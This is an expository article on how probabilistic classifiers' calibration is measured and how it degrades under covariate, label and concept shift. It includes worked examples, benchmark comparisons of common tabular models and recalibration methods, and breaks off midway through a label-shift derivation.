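# How classifier calibration degrades when test data differ from training data

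## What calibration is, how it is measured, and how data can shift

A probabilistic classifier takes a description of a case and returns a probability for each class the case might belong to. It is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a spam filter is calibrated, about 70% of the messages it gives a 70% chance of being junk turn out to be junk. The idea is older than machine learning. The survey *Classifier calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2023) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little too low.

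Calibration matters most when someone acts on the predicted probability itself. If a false alarm does four times as much harm as a missed case, acting only when the probability exceeds 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 minimizes expected harm. This threshold is correct only if cases with a predicted probability of 0.8 are positive 80% of the time.

Four kinds of classifier are widely used on tabular data, such as the rows and columns of records that banks and hospitals keep. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A support vector machine draws a boundary between the classes and returns a case's signed distance from it, which must be converted into a probability.

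Developers train a classifier on one body of data, the source data, and users apply it to another, the target data. The two rarely match. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, a bank may start lending to younger customers, or a disease may become rarer. Even a classifier that performed well on the source data may give unreliable probabilities on the target data.

### Calibration and the properties close to it

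Write X for the inputs that describe a case, Y for its label (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not) and f(X) for the probability that the classifier returns. The classifier is calibrated if

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

for every value that f(X) takes. The left-hand side is the average label among all cases that share a prediction, and since labels are 0 or 1, that average is simply the frequency of the event. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, define miscalibration as the typical distance between the two sides.

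Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so a classifier can be calibrated while being wrong about every individual. Suppose it predicts a 30% risk for each of 200 patients, but half of them have a true risk of 10% and the other half a true risk of 50%. The event's frequency in the group is 30%, as predicted, although no patient's true risk is 30%. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, distinguish this group-level property from the much stronger property of being right about each case, which nobody can check on real data because real data record outcomes, not their probabilities. The difference starts to matter when data shift. If the target data contain three high-risk patients for every low-risk one, the event's frequency among patients given a 30% prediction rises to 40%, even though no patient's risk has changed.

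Accuracy is the share of cases in which the most probable class, according to the classifier, is correct. A classifier that always assigned the correct class a probability of 60% would be perfectly accurate but poorly calibrated, because its 60% predictions would be right every time instead of 60% of the time.

Discrimination is how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged but makes well-calibrated probabilities too low. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers, Afrin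 and Shihab (2026) state the general result that any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves the AUC unchanged. A stable AUC on new data is therefore not evidence that the probabilities are still calibrated.

In medicine, poor calibration can change how many patients are selected for treatment. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, validated on two million patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for a version of the older Framingham model. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, but the Framingham model overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the Framingham model would select 206.

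Sharpness is how far the predicted probabilities lie from 50%, whether or not they are right. Predictions of 2% and 97% are sharper than predictions of 45% and 55%. A classifier's probabilities can become sharper on target data even as they get worse. Some authors, including Kumar and colleagues, instead use "sharpness" for a component of the Brier score that depends on the labels as well as the predictions.

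### The usual measures, worked on thirty cases

Most publications summarise miscalibration in one figure, the expected calibration error (ECE), as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, notes. Predictions from most classifiers are continuous, so hardly any two cases share exactly the same one, and the frequency at each exact value is out of reach. The remedy is to sort cases into bins of similar predictions. For each bin one takes the mean prediction p̄ₖ and the observed frequency ȳₖ, and then averages the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the N cases:

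ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

Silva Filho and colleagues give a toy dataset of thirty cases, ten of them positive, which fall into five equal-width bins as follows.

| Predictions | Cases | Mean prediction | Observed frequency | Gap | Cases × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| above 0.2, to 0.4 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| above 0.4, to 0.6 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
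| above 0.6, to 0.8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 3.40 |
| above 0.8 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to 5.63, and dividing by 30 gives an ECE of 0.188. (Silva Filho and colleagues round the gaps first and print 0.1873.) Most of the error comes from the fourth bin, where the classifier predicted a probability of about 77% for seven cases and only two were positive. The ECE does not show the direction of the errors, which in this example varies by bin. Predictions are too low in the two lowest bins and too high in the third and fourth.

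Medical statisticians prefer two numbers that do keep the direction. They regress the outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)): zero at 50%, 2.2 at 90%, −2.2 at 10%. The study plan *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia* sets out the regression in this form:

log-odds of the event = α + β × log-odds of the prediction

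Here β is the calibration slope and α is the intercept. A perfectly calibrated classifier has slope 1 and intercept 0. If the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is 0, events predicted at 90% happen 75% of the time and events predicted at 10% happen 25% of the time, so the predictions are too extreme. A slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. Statisticians often estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1 to measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall. An intercept of −1 then means that cases predicted at 50% have the event about 27% of the time.

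Van Calster and colleagues describe a logistic regression model for predicting obstructed coronary arteries, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. When researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it had a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a calibration slope of 0.63. Its predicted risks were too high overall and too spread out.

Two coefficients cannot describe every shape of error, and Van Calster and colleagues warn that a calibration curve can stray from the diagonal even when the slope is near 1 and the intercept is near 0. The slope alone is even less informative, because predictions that are all too high by the same amount in log-odds have a slope of exactly 1. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 recent papers using the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of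 calibration. With random forests, the regression also requires an adjustment to some predictions. A forest whose trees all agree returns exactly 0 or 1, which has no finite log-odds. The analyst has to move such predictions slightly inwards before fitting the regression, and the size of that change can affect the slope.

The Brier score and the log loss need neither bins nor a regression. Both compare each prediction pᵢ directly with its label yᵢ, and lower is better:

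Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

(Brier's original definition sums over both classes, so it gives twice the value.) The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that only reporting the true probability minimises the expected score. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The Brier score for a single case is at most 1, whereas the log loss is infinite if the classifier gave probability zero to an event that occurs. One wrongly recorded label can therefore dominate the log loss.

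Neither score measures calibration alone. Silva Filho and colleagues describe the standard decomposition into a calibration loss, the distance between predictions and observed frequencies, and a refinement loss, which remains because cases with the same prediction have different labels. On the thirty cases, the Brier score is 0.243. Calculated with the five bins, the calibration loss is about 0.064 and the refinement loss about 0.182. Their sum, about 0.246, is slightly higher than the Brier score because predictions vary within each bin.

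A classifier that ignores its inputs and predicts the class frequency, one third, for every case has an ECE of zero, because all thirty predictions land in one bin and their mean equals the observed frequency. But it can't tell cases apart, so its AUC is 0.5, compared with 0.67 for the toy classifier. Shaker and Hüllermeier make the same point with a football forecaster who gives the home team a 60% chance in every match.

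The effect appears in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026), which compared 21 models on a suite of tabular datasets. The constant model ranked first on an ECE-type calibration index, but on log loss it tended to beat only three of the other twenty.

A proper score usually ranks the constant prediction below an informative classifier, but in the toy data the constant has the better Brier score, 0.222 against 0.243. The classifier's lower refinement loss shows that it carries information, but its miscalibration raises the score by more than that information lowers it. Replacing its predictions with the observed frequency in each bin would lower the score to 0.182, though this figure is optimistic because it uses the same thirty labels to compute the frequencies and to score them. Telling whether a poor score reflects miscalibration or a lack of information requires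 a calibration measure, a proper score and the AUC together.

### What can mislead in an ECE figure

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 measures, many of them attempts to fix the ECE. The most visible problem with the ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Grouping the thirty toy cases into one bin instead of five lowers the ECE from 0.188 to 0.086, because predictions that are too high cancel predictions that are too low. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it, and they construct an extreme case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In their practical example, an image classifier's calibration error appeared to be 0.02 with the usual 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

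With limited data, ECE can instead overestimate miscalibration. Even for a perfectly calibrated classifier, the observed frequency in a small bin differs by chance from the average prediction, and because ECE uses absolute values, these differences add up instead of canceling out. If 200 perfectly calibrated predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and sorted into ten bins, sampling noise alone produces an ECE of about 0.07. With 20,000 predictions, it produces about 0.007.

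In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind a million times, with 200 cases, 15 equal-width bins and predictions modelled on those of a neural network. The ECE was systematically large even though the simulated model was perfectly calibrated. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) derives an approximation in which the estimate falls steadily as the sample grows and is most distorted for the best-calibrated models.

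Sample size matters in research on shift because the target sample is often smaller than the source sample. If ECE is ten times higher on 200 target cases than on 20,000 source cases, the difference in sample size may account for the entire increase. Comparing samples of equal size removes most of that problem. The choice of bins also partly helps. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins holding equal numbers of cases give less biased estimates than bins of equal width, although these equal-mass bins become very wide where predictions are sparse.

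When there are more than two classes, authors also differ over which probabilities to check. Top-label ECE takes only the highest probability for each case and compares these probabilities with how often the predicted class was right. Per-class (or classwise) ECE checks the probabilities for every class and averages the results. For the thirty toy cases, which come from a three-class problem, Silva Filho and colleagues obtain 0.212 by the first method and 0.179 by the second.

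The distinction can matter even with two classes. Suppose a classifier gives half of all patients an 80% chance of disease and the other half a 20% chance, but only 70% of the first group and 10% of the second have it. Every prediction is ten percentage points too high, so the ECE for the disease is 0.10. Top-label ECE instead uses the confidence in the predicted class, which is 80% for every patient ("diseased" in the first group, "healthy" in the second). The predicted class is correct for 70% of the first group and 90% of the second, which averages to 80%, so the top-label ECE is zero. One would expect this kind of error, with every predicted risk too high, after a disease becomes rarer.

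Some papers average squared gaps instead of absolute ones, which gives large gaps more weight, and usually take the square root at the end. In the toy data this gives 0.254, against 0.188 for the absolute version, and the fourth bin accounts for 85% of the squared total, compared with 60% of the absolute total. Another variant uses only the largest gap, which is 0.49 here. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) defines a squared ECE without the root, which would give 0.064. All four numbers describe the same predictions, so comparing results between papers requires first checking which formula each paper uses.

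ECE can also be misleading for rare events. Lane points out that if a classifier predicts 0.001 for events that happen at a rate of 0.01, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but the gap is only 0.009. A screening model for a rare disease can therefore have a tiny ECE even if its risk estimates are badly wrong.

Debiased estimators try to remove the small-sample inflation. The version that Kumar and colleagues recommend for the squared error, which comes from meteorology, subtracts from each bin an estimate of the gap that chance alone would produce:

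Σₖ (nₖ / N) × [(ȳₖ − p̄ₖ)² − ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ) / (nₖ − 1)]

Debiasing reduces the squared error for the toy data from 0.064 to 0.030. Individual terms can be negative, and so can the total. Without the fourth bin, the remaining 23 cases have an ordinary ECE of 0.097 but a debiased squared error of −0.022. Since a calibration error cannot be negative, *V-ECE* (2026) clips such results to zero and interprets them as "no detectable miscalibration". Miscalibration is hard to detect with only 23 cases, but readers could easily mistake a printed 0.000 for proof of perfect calibration.

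Small debiased values are hard to interpret even when they are positive. *T-Cal* (2022) compared them with the results of formal calibration tests for several image classifiers and found no clear relation between a value's size and whether the model passed the test.

These difficulties arise because no estimator can recover E[Y | f(X)] from a finite sample of continuous predictions without some assumption about how smoothly it varies. Kumar and colleagues and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* both make this point. In response, Afrin and Shihab use the Brier score and log loss as their main outcomes and treat the ECE as secondary, which is sensible for small target samples.

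### How data can shift

The average in E[Y | f(X)] is taken over a population, so it can change when the population changes. Calibration therefore depends on both the classifier and the distribution of cases. Afrin and Shihab call the requirement "local to a distribution", meaning that a classifier calibrated in one setting is not guaranteed to be calibrated in another.

A disease test can illustrate the main ways the population may change. The inputs X are a patient's age and the level of a blood marker, and the label Y is whether the patient has the disease.

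Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, the clinic may begin to receive more seventy-year-olds, though a seventy-year-old with a given marker level has the same chance of disease as before. The shift is harmless only for inputs that the source data covered. If the source data included no one over eighty, the classifier may have learned the wrong probability for those patients, even though P(Y | X) is unchanged.

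Under label shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. For example, when an outbreak ends, fewer patients are ill, but those who are ill have the same distribution of ages and marker levels as ill patients had before. A patient with a given marker level is therefore less likely to be ill than during the outbreak. If 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy patients exceed some level, a patient above that level has a 69% chance of being ill when 20% of all patients are ill, but a 32% chance when 5% are.

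Under concept shift, the probability of a label given the input changes. For example, if doctors adopt a stricter definition of the disease, patients of the same age with the same marker level will count as diseased less often.

Label shift also changes P(Y | X), as in the marker example, so it could strictly be classed as concept shift. By convention it keeps its own name when P(X | Y) is stable, because that stability makes the change in P(Y | X) predictable. Covariate shift and label shift exclude each other in all but special cases, because covariate shift leaves P(Y | X) fixed and label shift changes it.

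Terms for the types of shift vary between papers. Afrin and Shihab use "conditional shift" for a change in P(Y | X), but others use it for a change in P(X | Y). Silva Filho and colleagues refer to a change in class prior, which others call label shift, prior shift or target shift. Concept shift is often called "concept drift", though some authors use that phrase for any change over time. Clinical papers tend not to distinguish the types. For example, Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative risk scores*, use "calibration drift" for the decline in calibration as patients and practices change, whatever the type of shift behind it. The safest way to tell which type an author means is to check which probability is held fixed.

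Real shifts are usually mixtures of the pure types, because they rarely hold any distribution exactly fixed. Van Calster and colleagues mention that university hospitals may treat more patients with the disease in question than regional hospitals do. That difference alone would be label shift, but referral also selects for difficult cases, so the sick patients at a university hospital may differ from those elsewhere, which would change P(X | Y) too. The pure types are idealisations that make derivations possible, though an experimenter can impose them on a dataset by resampling it.

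Distortion is a change in how inputs are recorded or presented, such as added noise, a rotated image or a different measuring device. It describes the cause of a shift and can produce more than one type. Suppose a laboratory switches to an assay that reads 20% higher. The patients are the same and just as many are ill, but the recorded P(X) has changed. P(Y | X) has also changed, because a reading of 6 now means what a reading of 5 used to mean, and so has P(X | Y). In terms of the recorded inputs this is concept shift, although nothing about the disease has changed. By contrast, a photograph of a cat rotated by thirty degrees still plainly shows a cat, so one can reasonably say that P(Y | X) is unchanged and that the input comes from a region absent from the training data. Van Calster and colleagues list medical examples, including marker levels that vary with the assay kit and ultrasound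 readings that vary with the observer. Systematic differences of this kind between two settings lead to systematic differences in the predicted risks.

### Functions for recalibration

Recalibration fits a function that adjusts a trained classifier's probabilities without retraining the classifier. Fitting this function requires labelled cases that the classifier did not train on, because its predictions for its own training cases are usually too confident. How well the adjustment can work under shift depends largely on whether those cases come from the source or the target data.

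Platt scaling passes the classifier's score s through an S-shaped curve with two parameters, which the analyst chooses to minimise the log loss:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w × s + b)))

John Platt devised Platt scaling to turn the distances from a support vector machine into probabilities. For a classifier that already returns probabilities, s should be the log-odds of the prediction. Then w and b play the same roles as the calibration slope and intercept, and w = 1, b = 0 leaves already calibrated predictions unchanged. If s is the raw probability instead, the curve has the wrong shape for correcting overconfidence, and Silva Filho and colleagues show that it can make a calibrated classifier miscalibrated.

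Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. Among all non-decreasing functions g, it picks the one that minimises

Σᵢ (g(sᵢ) − yᵢ)²

and the solution is a staircase whose steps the data determine. This freedom lets it follow almost any monotone pattern of error, but with few cases it follows noise as well, and its end steps often sit at exactly 0 or 1, where a single surprise makes the log loss infinite.

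Temperature scaling has one parameter, T, which divides the log-odds:

g(p) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T)), with z = log(p / (1 − p))

With several classes, the classifier divides every class's raw score by the same T before converting the scores into probabilities. With two classes, a T above 1 moves predictions towards 50% and a T below 1 moves them away from it. A prediction of exactly 50% stays the same, so the method can correct predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough, but it has no term for correcting risks that are all too high.

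Venn-ABERS prediction runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, adding the case to the calibration data once with the label 0 and once with the label 1. The two fits give the new case two probabilities, p₀ and p₁, and a common way to merge them is

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

so that 0.60 and 0.70 become 0.64. Manokhin and Grønhaug describe the interval from p₀ to p₁ as guaranteed to contain the true probability, which is more than the theory delivers. The guarantee is that whichever of the two numbers matches the case's actual label is calibrated, in the group sense of E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A shift between source and target breaks that condition when the calibration cases come from the source.

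## How well calibrated the standard classifiers are before any shift

Many classifiers are miscalibrated even on new cases from the same distribution as their training data. The direction of the error depends largely on how the classifier computes its probabilities. The size of the error depends on the amount of training data and on the developer's choices, such as how deep to grow decision trees or whether to oversample a rare class.

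### How each classifier arrives at a probability

Logistic regression models the log-odds of the event as a weighted sum of the d inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

Training finds the weights that minimise the log loss. Without a penalty on large weights, the predictions have a calibration slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of exactly 0 on the training data, because otherwise rescaling the weights would lower the loss.

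The calibration slope usually falls below 1 on new cases because the weights fit both real patterns and chance patterns in the training sample, and the chance ones do not recur. With more inputs, the weights can fit more chance patterns. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) cites a 2021 theorem by Bai and colleagues that the overconfidence is on the order of d/n, where d is the number of inputs and n is the number of training cases. With 1,000 cases, going from 10 inputs to 100 would make the predictions roughly ten times as overconfident. If some weighted sum separates the two classes perfectly in the training data, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and the predictions move toward 0 and 1. A penalty on large weights limits this overconfidence.

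Logistic regression can also make errors that more data does not fix. Shaker and Hüllermeier generated two classes of points from bell-shaped distributions, so they knew the true probability for every case. When both classes had the same spread, the true log-odds were a weighted sum of the inputs, and logistic regression came closer to the true probabilities than a random forest or a support vector machine. When the spreads differed, the true log-odds also depended on the squares of the inputs, and logistic regression gave biased probabilities.

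Naive Bayes, an older and simpler classifier, starts from the class frequencies and multiplies the odds by a separate factor for each input, as if the inputs were independent within each class. In the earlier marker example, a high reading is nine times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones, so it multiplies the odds of illness by 9 and gives a probability of 69% when 20% of patients are ill. If the dataset contains the same marker twice under different names, naive Bayes multiplies by 9 twice and predicts 95%, although the second column adds no information. Logistic regression would split the weight between the two columns. Real inputs are seldom exact copies, but they are often correlated, so naive Bayes's probabilities tend to be too extreme however large the training sample is.

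A random forest trains each tree on a bootstrap sample, a random draw with replacement from the training data. Each tree returns the event's frequency among the training cases in the leaf that a new case reaches, and the forest averages these frequencies over its T trees:

p = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ

Averaging the trees' predictions pulls them away from 0 and 1. When the true probability is close to 1, a tree's prediction can be far too low but only slightly too high, so the errors do not cancel and the average is too low.

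Deep trees can have the opposite effect. With a single input variable, a tree that keeps splitting until every leaf is pure gives a new case the label of its nearest neighbour in the bootstrap sample. Each training case appears in about 63% of bootstrap samples, so about 63% of the trees return the label of the new case's nearest neighbour in the full training set. If the labels are fair coin flips, the forest predicts at least 63% or at most 37% for essentially every case, although the true probability is always 50%.

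Shaker and Hüllermeier found this kind of overconfidence in simulations where the classes overlapped heavily and the trees had no depth limit, the default in the Python library scikit-learn. The problem eased with more inputs, because the trees became more diverse. In another simulation, they compared maximum depths of 2, 4 and 8, and 4 gave the best-calibrated forest. Trees that are too shallow group cases with different risks, and those that are too deep estimate each probability from only a few cases.

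A support vector machine does not estimate probabilities. Its training objective stops penalising a case that lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary. With unlimited data and a flexible enough boundary, the ideal score is +1 wherever the event is more likely than not and −1 everywhere else, so a 60% case and a 95% case get the same score. In practice the scores vary, and Platt scaling turns them into probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve. The shape of this curve is exactly right if the scores within each class follow normal distributions with equal variance. In Shaker and Hüllermeier's demonstration, the resulting probabilities curved away from the true ones. An SVM probability therefore depends on two fitted models, the SVM and the Platt curve, and a shift can invalidate either.

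Gradient boosting builds up a score F one tree at a time and treats it as a log-odds:

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η hₘ(x), with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−F))

Here hₘ is the m-th tree and η is the learning rate. Each tree fits the remaining error, y − p. For a training case with label 1, that error is positive however high p is, so every tree that can isolate the case raises its score. If such a case starts at 50% and sits alone in its leaf each time, a standard update rule with a learning rate of 0.1 raises its prediction to 82% after ten trees and more than 99% after fifty. Its true probability may be only 60%, and similar new cases will receive the same inflated score. Larger leaves and a lower learning rate slow this increase. Early stopping, which ends training when the log loss on held-out data stops improving, can halt it.

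### The older ranking and the recent comparisons

In an influential 2005 study by Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana, boosted trees and support vector machines gave poor probabilities before recalibration, naive Bayes gave probabilities that were too extreme, and logistic regression and random forests did comparatively well. The boosted trees' predictions were too close to 0.5, the opposite of the error described above. The study used AdaBoost, an earlier boosting algorithm that minimises a different loss and whose raw scores are not log-odds, so its result for boosted trees does not carry over directly to modern libraries such as XGBoost.

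The benchmark by Manokhin and Grønhaug gives a more current picture of classifiers used largely out of the box. They ran 21 models on 30 binary datasets with five-fold cross-validation, which makes 150 test results per model. Manokhin later reanalysed these results, ranking the models on AUC and on a calibration test called the Spiegelhalter Z-statistic:

Z = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √( Σᵢ (1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) )

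For a calibrated classifier, Z lies outside ±1.96 in about 5% of large samples. The table gives average ranks from 1 (best) to 21 (worst).

| Model | AUC rank | Calibration rank |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction (class frequency) | 20.53 | 2.07 |
| Support vector machine | 16.67 | 3.93 |
| Gradient boosting (scikit-learn) | 7.83 | 7.42 |
| Logistic regression | 15.34 | 7.86 |
| CatBoost | 4.36 | 7.93 |
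| Random forest | 9.05 | 10.29 |
| LightGBM | 6.93 | 13.23 |
| XGBoost | 9.07 | 16.65 |
| Naive Bayes | 15.10 | 18.31 |

As earlier work found, naive Bayes is poorly calibrated. It had the worst calibration rank of all 21 models, and its log loss tended to be worse than that of the constant prediction.

Calibration varies widely among gradient boosting libraries. The test found significant miscalibration in 96.7% of results for XGBoost, 80.7% for LightGBM and 40.0% for CatBoost. The benchmark did not test why they differ, but default settings are one plausible reason. XGBoost's default learning rate is 0.3, while scikit-learn's standard gradient boosting uses 0.1 and shallower trees, which should move predicted probabilities toward 0 and 1 more slowly.

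The support vector machine's high calibration rank may not be a real reversal of the 2005 result. Manokhin and Grønhaug do not say how they converted its scores into probabilities. If they used Platt scaling, the usual method in scikit-learn, the rank describes an SVM that had already been recalibrated. They also coded categories as integers and applied no model-specific preprocessing, which probably hurt both the SVM and logistic regression. A classifier that finds little signal and predicts close to the class frequency can easily pass a calibration test, as the constant prediction does.

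When predictions fall on both sides of 50%, the test, like top-label ECE, can miss uniform overestimation, because the factor (1 − 2p) in its formula changes sign at 50%. If a classifier is ten points too high at both 20% and 80%, and equally many cases receive each prediction, the two errors cancel and Z stays near zero. If its predictions are too extreme on both sides, the errors add up, so the test is good at catching overconfident boosted trees. Manokhin warns of nearly the opposite weakness, describing the test as mainly a check on whether the average prediction matches the event rate and saying that it can miss errors of slope. For an error of a given size, |Z| also grows with the square root of the sample size, so the share of significant results does not show how large the errors were.

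In their own comparison, Shaker and Hüllermeier tuned most of the models and ran ten-fold cross-validation five times on 30 datasets of 130 to 14,980 cases. The mean log loss was 0.281 for tuned XGBoost, 0.302 for a tuned forest, 0.332 for logistic regression, 0.373 for the support vector machine and 0.895 for naive Bayes. XGBoost therefore had the best probabilities of these five by this measure, although it was the worst calibrated of the boosting libraries with default settings. It is unclear how much tuning contributed, because the column for untuned XGBoost repeats the naive Bayes figures.

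A default forest of 100 trees had a mean log loss of 0.340, compared with 0.303 for a forest of 500 trees. This is probably because a larger forest less often predicts a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which log loss penalizes very heavily when the prediction is wrong.

Log loss mixes calibration with discrimination, so the ECE would be a useful check on these results. Shaker and Hüllermeier report it, and forests score well. But some of the printed values cannot be the usual ECE, which never exceeds the square root of the Brier score. For logistic regression on one dataset, they print an ECE of 0.103 and a Brier score of 0.0070, whose square root is 0.084. Their proper scores are therefore safer evidence than their ECE ranking.

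The newer studies support forests' reputation for good calibration only for certain depths and sizes. In Manokhin's analysis, the default forest ranked in the middle of the classifiers tested, with a mean |Z| just above 1.96. Logistic regression did better on the calibration test, but the benchmark datasets cannot show how closely its assumptions held.

### How often recalibration helps when nothing has shifted

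If a classifier has a systematic error, recalibration on held-out source data should reduce it. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that, across all 21 models, beta calibration, a three-parameter relative of Platt scaling, lowered the log loss in 67.1% of cases. Venn-ABERS did so in 63.2% and Platt scaling in 49.8%. The average reduction was 13.7% for beta calibration, 14.2% for Venn-ABERS and 9.8% for Platt scaling. Isotonic regression slightly increased the log loss on average.

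These averages hide large differences between classifiers. Manokhin reports the following changes after Venn-ABERS prediction.

| Library | Change in log loss | Share of results with lower log loss | Change in Brier score | Share of results with lower Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −12.6% | 84.7% | −5.0% | 66.7% |
| LightGBM | −6.5% | 63.3% | −1.5% | 43.3% |
| CatBoost | +2.1% | 24.0% | +2.2% | 18.0% |

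(A second table in the same paper gives a reduction of 10.8% for XGBoost's log loss.) XGBoost's mean |Z| fell from 8.70 to 1.26. CatBoost's also fell, by about a third, but its Brier score and log loss got worse. Part of the harm may come from training on less data rather than from the recalibration function, because the calibration cases were taken out of the training set. The AUC of all three libraries fell by 0.6% to 0.7%, which is consistent with that explanation, although ties introduced by the recalibration can also lower the AUC.

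Gains from recalibration were much smaller in a larger benchmark, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), which combined 104 binary datasets with eight models, including logistic regression, random forests and the three boosting libraries, for 832 experiments. Each experiment compared recalibration methods by the change in Brier score. A method's win rate was the share of competing methods it beat, with the original predictions counted as a competitor. The original predictions had a win rate of about 0.5, and the best methods reached only about 0.6. Several methods made predictions worse, including those that replace each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin.

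The gap most likely comes from how the models were trained. Manokhin and Grønhaug did no tuning, whereas CalArena used the best settings for each model. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, describes the collection of predictions that CalArena uses. Training of the boosted trees in that collection stopped early, based on validation log loss, before the scores became too extreme, which left less for recalibration to correct. Developers had also already used the validation data to choose settings and stopping points, so the models look slightly better on the data used to fit the recalibration function than they would on new data.

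CalArena also helps explain the mixed record of Platt scaling. Berta and colleagues tested it on raw probabilities, as scikit-learn applies it, and on log-odds. The raw-probability version made the classical tabular models' predictions worse, but the log-odds version was among the best methods on average across the three binary benchmarks, two of which covered newer tabular models and image classifiers.

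Tuning a forest can improve its probability estimates as much as recalibrating it. Shaker and Hüllermeier found no method that consistently improved on a well-tuned forest. In one simulation, no recalibrated forest came as close to the true probabilities as the tuned forest did, even when the calibration set was as large as the training set. On the 30 real datasets, Platt scaling gave a mean log loss of 0.292, slightly better than the tuned forest's 0.302. Isotonic regression raised it to 1.02, probably because it assigned some outcomes probabilities of 0 or 1, and log loss penalizes such predictions very heavily when they are wrong, so a few errors were enough to raise the mean.

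### How a starting error combines with a shift

A classifier's calibration error before a shift affects how it appears to respond to the shift. In the marker example, the chance of illness after a high reading falls from 69% to 32% when the share of patients who are ill drops from 20% to 5%. Of three classifiers trained before the change, one is correct, one pulls its predictions towards the middle, and one is the naive Bayes model that counts the marker twice. None of them changes its prediction when the disease becomes rarer.

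| Classifier | Prediction for a high reading | Error at 20% prevalence | Error at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulled towards the middle | 50% | 19 points too low | 18 points too high |
| Correct before the change | 69% | none | 37 points too high |
| Naive Bayes, marker counted twice | 95% | 26 points too high | 63 points too high |

The shift moves every error by the same 37 points. For these patients, the first classifier's error reverses direction but stays almost the same size, so an ECE based on them would wrongly make the classifier appear to have withstood the shift. The naive Bayes model is the worst both before and after the shift.

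Slope errors combine in a similar way. Suppose the inputs become less informative, so that every true log-odds shrinks to 0.8 times its former value. A forest with a slope of 1.25 on the source data, which means its predictions were not extreme enough, would then have a slope of 1. It would be better calibrated on the target data than on the source data, even though the model had not changed. A boosted model's slope would fall from 0.8 to 0.64, and its 90% predictions would come true about 80% of the time instead of 85%. Someone who measured calibration only on the target data might conclude that forests are robust to shift and boosted trees are not, although the same change had multiplied both slopes by 0.8.

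## What theory predicts for each kind of shift

For each pure type of shift, we can derive the probability that a classifier should report on the target data, and therefore the error in its old predictions. Each result is exact when its assumptions hold and there is no sampling noise, but real data meet those assumptions only roughly. As before, f(x) is the classifier's prediction for a case with inputs x, and r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x) is the true risk of such a case in the source data.

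### Label shift

Bayes' rule splits the odds of the event into two factors:

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)]

The first factor compares how common the inputs x are among positives and among negatives. Label shift keeps the distribution of inputs within each class fixed, so this factor does not change. The other factor, the class odds, does. Dividing the equation for the target data by the one for the source data gives the correction:

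new odds = old odds × (new class odds / old class odds)

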